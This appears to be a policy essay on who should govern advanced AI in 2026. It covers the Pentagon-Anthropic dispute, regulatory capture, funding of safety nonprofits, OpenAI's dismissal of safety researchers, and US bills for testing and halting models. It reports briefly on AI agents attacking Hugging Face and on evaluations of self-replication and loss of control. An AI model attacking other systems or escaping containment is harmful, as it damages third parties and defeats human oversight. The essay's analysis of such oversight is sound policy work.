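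Meanwhile, Constantin reported that the Pentagon had moved 90% of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers by early September, and it expected to move the rest by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business.

The dispute is good evidence that a government may punish a developer for restricting the government's use of its AI, though it doesn't show that officials planned to spy on Americans. It also shows that one company's terms provide little protection, because they restrain the military only until a rival offers a similar model without them. An act of Congress banning the same uses would bind the Pentagon and every supplier.

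### Rules that protect big companies or outlast their purpose

Large companies can afford rules that small ones cannot. Suppose the law requires a test that costs $5 million. A company with $50 billion in annual sales would spend 0.01% of its revenue on the test, while a start-up with $10 million in sales would spend half. A large developer may therefore support strict rules even if they do little for safety, as the Trump administration suspects when it talks of "moat-digging". California's law avoids most of this problem by exempting smaller companies from its main duties, but that also exempts a small company with a dangerous model.

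Early rules can also use the wrong measure of danger. California and the EU both treat the amount of computing used to train a model as a sign of danger. Suppose better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds every year. A model that needs 10²⁶ calculations today, California's threshold, would need about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. It would then fall outside California's law despite being just as dangerous. The European Commission can adjust the EU's threshold without a new law, which helps if officials keep up with better training methods.

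Critics of AI regulation often cite America's environmental reviews. In 2005 Congress sped up these reviews for some oil and gas drilling but not for wind and solar farms, so reviews meant to protect the environment ended up holding back clean energy.

AI rules can also disappear too easily. In 2023 President Biden ordered companies to share the results of safety tests on their largest models. Hastings-Woodhouse describes this as the only binding federal rule specifically on the development of the most advanced AI. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A law that expired after five years unless Congress renewed it would be harder for a new president to cancel than an executive order, and easier to correct than a permanent law.

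### Is AI a normal technology?

In 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That would leave time to control AI with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system can access. They also think estimates of extinction risk are too speculative to guide policy.

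Narayanan and Kapoor oppose policies that keep powerful AI in a few trusted hands because such policies are hard to enforce, concentrate power and leave everyone exposed if one of those few fails. They would rather make society more resilient to attacks and accidents of any kind. For example, a model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a fraudster's, so Narayanan and Kapoor would put more effort into email filters and less into safeguards on the model.

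Evidence from 2026 supports the case for resilience. The best downloadable models trail the leading closed ones in cyber ability by only a few months, so restricting a closed model only briefly delays wide access to similar abilities. In the British testing institute's July experiment, two ordinary defences, a wary volunteer and general security monitoring, were effective. Anthropic also contributed to resilience in April when it decided to share its Mythos model for defensive security work, which gave defenders a chance to fix weaknesses early.

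The attack on Hugging Face fits the theory less well. According to Mills, unreleased models carried it out, so slow adoption of AI by hospitals or banks offered no protection. AI developers are also increasingly using AI to build their next models, which could shorten the time Narayanan and Kapoor are counting on.

They could reply, correctly, that the attack was a security failure, that better containment would have prevented it, and that it fell far short of a catastrophe. But incidents that people recovered from cannot settle the main disagreement, which is whether AI could cause a disaster from which nobody can recover.

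Resilience also depends on governments. Public health agencies have to detect new pathogens, and legislatures have to protect whistleblowers and require companies to report incidents. The normal-technology view is therefore an argument against licensing and state monopolies, but it is compatible with a large role for government.

### Which arguments apply to any state role?

The argument about incentives counts against every kind of state involvement, while the strength of the others depends on what the state does. This table gives a rough judgement of how strong each argument is against four designs.

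| Argument | State-run AI project | Power to stop a model | Duties to test and report | Research funding and emergency planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad incentives | Strong | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Racing | Strong | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| Seizure of power | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Capture and outdated rules | Moderate | Strong | Moderate | Weak |
| Normal technology | Strong | Strong | Weak | Weak |

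A power to stop models is the most difficult case because it could prevent a disaster, but officials could also abuse it. In 2026, officials twice stretched laws that Congress had written for other purposes. Hegseth used a rule against sabotage on an American company that had refused a contract term, and the Commerce Department used export controls to take two models offline worldwide. Officials could stretch a new power in the same way. A narrow legal test, published reasons, a fixed end date, quick court review and evidence from independent examiners would make that harder.

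Yet the same two cases weaken the argument against such a law. The US government had no AI safety statute when it put heavy pressure on a developer, so declining to pass one would not protect companies from interference. Officials could still improvise with older laws, none of which defines when an AI model is too dangerous to run.

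## Which parts of the work should stay outside government?

People outside government are better than officials at exploring strange ideas, starting quickly and criticising the state, so they should keep doing much of the research and some of the testing. But they have no right to decide how much danger the public must accept, and a company can refuse them access. Members of Congress and policy researchers have proposed several ways to combine outside expertise with public authority. The proposals differ most in who examines a model and who can stop its release.

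### What outsiders do better

A nonprofit can act on an idea before most officials take it seriously. Christiano's Alignment Research Center checked whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire money and computers without help before OpenAI released it in March 2023. Britain's testing institute opened eight months later. In September 2023, the centre's testing team, now a separate nonprofit called METR, proposed that companies promise specific protections for specific levels of danger. Anthropic adopted such a policy the same month, and California passed its law requiring safety plans two years later.

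Small groups can also achieve a lot with little money. The British parliamentary group for future generations had paid for only one year of full-time work by the time it recruited its 75th parliamentarian, according to Cargill and John (2021) in *The Long View*, a book of essays on philanthropy and the long-term future.

In the same book, Robert Kerslake, a former head of the British civil service, and the archivist Christine Wagg argue that some philanthropists plan further ahead than the British government does. Their example is George Peabody, an American banker who gave £500,000 in the 1860s to house London's poor. His trust still exists more than 150 years after his death. Kerslake and Wagg want the government to support philanthropists, work with them and learn from them.

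The example is selective. Kerslake chaired Peabody's trust, Wagg worked there, and the book's editors ran an organisation that advises wealthy donors. Many Victorian charities disappeared. Peabody's housing met only a small part of the need, and by 1980 local councils housed about three in ten British households. Philanthropy helped show that decent, cheap housing was possible, but building it on a large scale took public money.

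Donors can decide faster than governments. In April 2020 a private fund called Fast Grants promised Covid researchers an answer within 48 hours. Britain's Alignment Project, announced in July 2025, chose its first projects the following February. A slower review may pick better projects, but AI research can change a lot in seven months.

Nonprofits are also not bound by civil service pay grades, and they can hire people who would struggle to get a security clearance, including many foreign researchers. They can publicly criticise the government, as the AI Now Institute did when Britain's testing institute turned towards defence.

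### How much donors and governments spend

There is no official total for private giving to AI safety, but rough estimates for 2024 are a little over $100 million, with more than half from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving). Britain's AI testing institute now has a budget of similar size.

| Funder | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| All private donors | 2024 | A little over $100 million |
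| Open Philanthropy's call for technical safety research | 2025 | About $40 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, mostly for AI | 2025 | About $34 million |
| UK AI Security Institute | 2025/26 | £66 million (about $88 million) |
| US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI | 2024 | Up to $10 million |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Five years from 2024/25 | C$50 million (about US$36 million) |

The comparison is rough, because the British institute spends much of its money on testing, while donors also pay for training and campaigns. Companies also spend on safety but seldom publish comparable figures.

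Private giving to AI safety could soon grow a lot. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion, with no timetable, to health and to protecting society from AI's risks. If it spent 1% of that on AI safety in one year, the $250 million would be more than twice what all private donors gave in 2024. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which will be easier now that the company has gone public.

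This money would be less independent than it looks, because donors whose wealth consists of shares in AI companies would be paying for research that might conclude those companies should slow down. Some existing donors have a similar conflict. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, was an early investor in Anthropic. Such donors may still fund harsh criticism, but the field also needs money from other sources to be credible.

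### No mandate and no guaranteed access

Nonprofits can recommend a limit on risk, but nobody has elected them to set one, and many of them accept this. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders. They asked Congress to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding safety standards, to require independent audits, and to leave states free to go further.

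Evaluators also depend on companies for access, which can be a problem even for government testers. British testers found a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards before its launch. OpenAI said it had fixed the weakness and confirmed the fix with its own tests. But the British testers could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had only OpenAI's word that the safeguards worked. A small nonprofit has even less power to insist on another test.

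### The OpenAI dismissals

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed how fragile an evaluator's access to a company's staff can be. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 1 October, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In an open letter a week later, the three denied mishandling sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

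Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, set out both accounts:

- **OpenAI** said an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say publicly what information was involved.
- **The researchers** said the company had put its own interests before safety. Korbak said that OpenAI gave the way he had communicated with METR as the reason, without further details, although talking to METR was his job. The letter said that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it.

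Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still tell it more than company rules allow. A company can also enforce a confidentiality rule more strictly against people whose work embarrasses it. Without knowing what the researchers shared, outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissals were fair.

The researchers feared that OpenAI's statements about them had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. If so, METR and other evaluators will learn less from the people who know the models best, regardless of who was right. California protects employees who report serious dangers, but it may not protect routine technical conversations with a nonprofit. A law could fix this by stating what employees may tell an approved evaluator. Companies would then also know what they can keep confidential.

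### Who would examine models, and who could stop them?

Three bills now before Congress or in draft would give the US government power to block dangerous models. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared them on 4 December. The table lists them beside three designs that rely less on new law.

| Design | Who sets the standard | Who examines | Who can stop a release | Who pays the examiners | How it could fail |
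|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government | Government staff inside companies | Commerce secretary | Taxpayers | Too few skilled examiners, or examiners who grow too close to the company |
| MONITOR Act | A new federal regulator | Licensed private verifiers | The regulator, by refusing a licence | Probably developers | Long delays, or verifiers who please their clients |
| FRONTIER Act | Mostly developers, within federal minimum requirements | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce secretary, in an emergency | Developers | A vague standard and lenient verifiers |
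| Industry self-regulation | Companies, with public advice | The industry body | The industry body, if members obey it | Companies | Leading companies write rules that suit themselves |
| Federal research centres | Federal agencies | The centres | Nobody, under the present voluntary review | Taxpayers | Agencies ignore the findings |
| International body started by donors | The body's experts | The same experts | Nobody, unless governments agree | Donors, then perhaps governments | Companies refuse access |

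None of the bills is close to becoming law. Only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties. Any bill that this Congress has not passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

### Government examiners inside companies

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally and again before release. This would cover the period before release, which the EU may be unable to regulate. Models would have to meet government standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against others. Under that rule, Hugging Face could have sued OpenAI without proving that anyone meant to attack it.

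According to Hashim and colleagues, under the draft CAISI could also make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a required level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research. A regulator's limit would apply to all American developers at once, so none would have to slow down alone.

Representative Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor of a bipartisan AI safety bill, said it would bring in "an outside set of eyes" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The sponsors would leave states free to adopt stronger rules.

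Most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. If models kept improving at the pace British testers found in some areas, their performance would rise nearly fivefold before the examiners began their main work.

Examiners who work inside a company can still miss what matters. In 2012, about 65 federal examiners worked inside JPMorgan Chase when traders in its London office lost more than $6 billion. A Senate investigation found that the bank had withheld important information from its regulator. AI examiners would need their own access to models and test records instead of relying on the company's summaries. Rotating them between companies could also help keep them independent.

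The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the government could assess models faster and more independently than a new private industry could, because only about five companies build the most advanced ones. It also warns that if a developer can release a model whenever CAISI misses a testing deadline, the test will constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and equipment to finish on time.

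### Licensed private verifiers

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. It would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, and private groups called independent verification organisations would do the examining. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies and said the law should require every company to have them (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

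The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan revised in the autumn, also relies on private verifiers but sets no binding federal safety standards. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how the July version would have worked:

1. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years hires a licensed verifier.
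2. The verifier can see the company's unedited records at any time.
3. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours.
4. The secretary can suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding.
5. A final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it only with a new finding.

The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Federal officials could not cite imminent catastrophic risk to restrict a model under any other law. These limits would have made it harder to repeat the secret order that took Anthropic's models offline in June, though officials might still have cited a different danger.

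The July version's standard for everyday oversight was much weaker. A company's safeguards would be "acceptable" if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. A model with $100 billion in expected benefits and a 1-in-100 chance of causing a $5 trillion disaster would pass, because the expected loss is $50 billion. The company and its customers would receive most of the benefits, while everyone would share the risk.

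The July text also did little to set up the regulator. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that a single line in the definitions created the official who would license the verifiers and write the rules. The bill's original sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, is not formally backing the revised version, which, unlike the July text, does not block stronger state laws.

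The idea of private verifiers comes partly from a 2023 proposal for "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. Government would set the goals, and licensed private regulators would compete to find the best way to meet them. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that competition would reward fast, competent verifiers, and that the threat of losing a licence would keep them honest. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* adds that the necessary tests do not exist yet. Competing verifiers might invent them faster than a single agency, although Britain's institute has already designed many tests itself.

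Competition for clients can also make verifiers lenient. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid private agencies to rate the mortgage investments they were selling. One of them, Moody's, later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006. AI verifiers would have even fewer possible clients, so a verifier with two clients could lose half its income by offending one.

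A government can weaken this incentive by choosing the auditor and paying it from a common fund. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat, India, in an experiment published in 2013. Normally each factory hired its own pollution auditor, and auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. The researchers instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, and the factories cut their pollution. The factories were much easier to measure than an AI model, but the change would cost little to copy and would improve the audits promised in the White House Accord.

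### An industry body under public oversight

A self-regulatory organisation is a body run by an industry that sets and enforces rules for its members, usually under a public regulator. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, expects the Trump administration to let the six companies in the White House Accord create such a body. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), he writes that the accord already encourages the companies to meet regularly and agree on standards.

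Nguyen thinks nobody will trust six companies that define safety, choose what to measure and pick their own judges. He expects them to concentrate on whether AI can automate its own development, on cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and on whether systems stay under control. Those are the main catastrophic risks, so this focus would help prevent a disaster, but it could leave out other harms, such as leaks of personal data. He wants the body to admit hospitals, banks, government laboratories and public-interest groups as a second class of member. If the companies rejected these members' advice, the members could say so publicly or appeal to a government overseer.

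His model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American brokers. Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, oversaw FINRA when he ran the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The Council on Foreign Relations attributes FINRA's legitimacy to its thousands of members and its independent board, which includes public representatives.

FINRA also has legal backing. The SEC approves its main rules, and most brokers who deal with the public must join, so expulsion can end a firm's business. An AI company could leave a voluntary body the day after the body objected to a release. With only six companies in the body, members might also hesitate to punish a rival in case they were next.

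Public supervision could give the companies more protection from antitrust suits, but that protection could also cover agreements that harm customers, as it did in finance. For most of their history, American stock exchanges fixed the commissions that brokers charged. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that antitrust law did not forbid this, because the SEC supervised the rates. The SEC ended fixed commissions the same year, and charges for large investors fell sharply. An AI body with similar protection could agree on a safe pace of development, but it could also keep out competitors despite official supervision.

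### Federal research centres as examiners

The Federation of American Scientists wants government-funded research centres to assess AI models before federal agencies make the final decision. The government already divides the work this way when it approves cloud computing services for its own use. The proposed centres include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which have experience of AI and cybersecurity.

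These centres have secure buildings, technical staff and defence contracts, so they could start sooner than a new industry of verifiers. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, which keeps them independent of AI developers. The extra step would take time and money, but the federation considers both manageable.

The centres are less independent of the government. Several depend on contracts with the Pentagon, which spent much of 2026 in dispute with Anthropic. Even if a centre assessed an Anthropic model fairly, people might not trust its verdict. Such verdicts would be easier to believe if the centres published their methods where this is safe and let a second examiner check a sample of results.

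### An international body started by donors

Philanthropists can also start an international body before governments have agreed on a treaty. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, offered the IAEA $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett to create a reserve of nuclear fuel. Countries could draw on it if their supplies failed, which would give them less reason to enrich uranium themselves. The gift was conditional on governments contributing another $100 million, which they did by 2009. The reserve, in Kazakhstan, received its first fuel in 2019.

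An AI version could begin as a testing laboratory with scientists from several countries, and donors could promise more money if governments joined. The laboratory could help countries that have no testing institute, and it might find it easier than a government agency would to work with both American and Chinese researchers. But the fuel bank took 13 years, even with a generous gift and an existing international agency to run it. A new laboratory would also need access to unreleased models, and donors cannot force developers to provide it. In its early years, the laboratory would be most useful for testing downloadable models and agreeing on methods.

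### A model that might help make a pathogen

Suppose a company plans to release a model in three weeks, and its engineers already use it every day. One of the company's tests suggests that the model could guide someone with little training through making a dangerous virus.

The result could be a false alarm. Suppose that 5 of every 100 new models have this ability, and that the test detects 90% of them but wrongly flags 10% of the others. It would flag 4.5 dangerous models and 9.5 safe ones on average, so a flagged model has about a 32% chance of being dangerous. If a second, equally accurate test that does not share the first one's mistakes also flags the model, the chance rises to 81%. An examiner who only rereads the company's results adds much less.

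Under the SAFE AI Act, government examiners should have tested the model before the engineers started using it. They could repeat the test without the model's safeguards, and the commerce secretary could block the release. But during the first 18 months, the examiners might not have started work yet, and somebody would have to warn the secretary in time for an emergency order.

Under the MONITOR Act, the company could not release the model without approval, so a slow or undecided regulator would delay the release rather than allow it. But the licence Hashim and colleagues describe is for release, so it might not stop the engineers from using the model or protect it from thieves.

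Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, much would depend on how "imminent" was interpreted. The company could argue that an unreleased model threatens nobody yet. If its verifier agreed, the company would follow its own safety plan. If the verifier disagreed, the secretary would be told within 72 hours and could suspend internal use as well as the launch.

An industry body would be best placed to warn the other developers, whose next models might have the same ability within months. It could ask them all to run the same test and delay release until they had a fix. It would have to do this without circulating the dangerous instructions, and a member determined to launch could ignore the request unless the law required compliance.

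A federal research centre with the right biologists would probably give the most reliable answer, because it could compare the model's advice with classified knowledge about pathogens that most private verifiers cannot see. But the current federal review is voluntary and covers only cyber abilities, so Congress would have to extend it to biology and make it compulsory before the answer could stop anything.

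The donor-funded body could not delay the launch, but it could help to protect people even after the model had become freely downloadable. Someone who wants to build a virus may need to order DNA from a commercial supplier. In 2024 the Nuclear Threat Initiative helped to set up the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a Geneva organisation that works on how suppliers screen such orders. A warning through a body like this could reach suppliers in many countries.

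A government could use several of these designs at once. Its own examiners could delay the launch for a few weeks while a research centre repeated the test and an industry body alerted other developers. Someone outside government would still have to check the examiners, who might miss a danger or invent one to punish a company. Nonprofits such as METR could do this checking if the law guaranteed them access to the test records and protected the employees who spoke to them.
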